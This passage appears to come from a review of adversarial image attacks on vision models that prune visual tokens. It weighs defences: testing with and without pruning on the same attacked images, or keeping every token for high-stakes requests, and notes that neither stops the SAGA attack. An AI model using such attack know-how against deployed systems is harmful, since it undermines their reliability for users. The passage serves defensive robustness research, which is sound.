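Both later papers recommend testing models with and without pruning on the same attacked images. This reveals the weakness before release, but running both versions for every request would take more compute than not pruning. A system could instead keep every token for requests where a wrong answer would be harmful. That prevents failures that occur only with pruning, but not SAGA, which doesn't depend on pruning.
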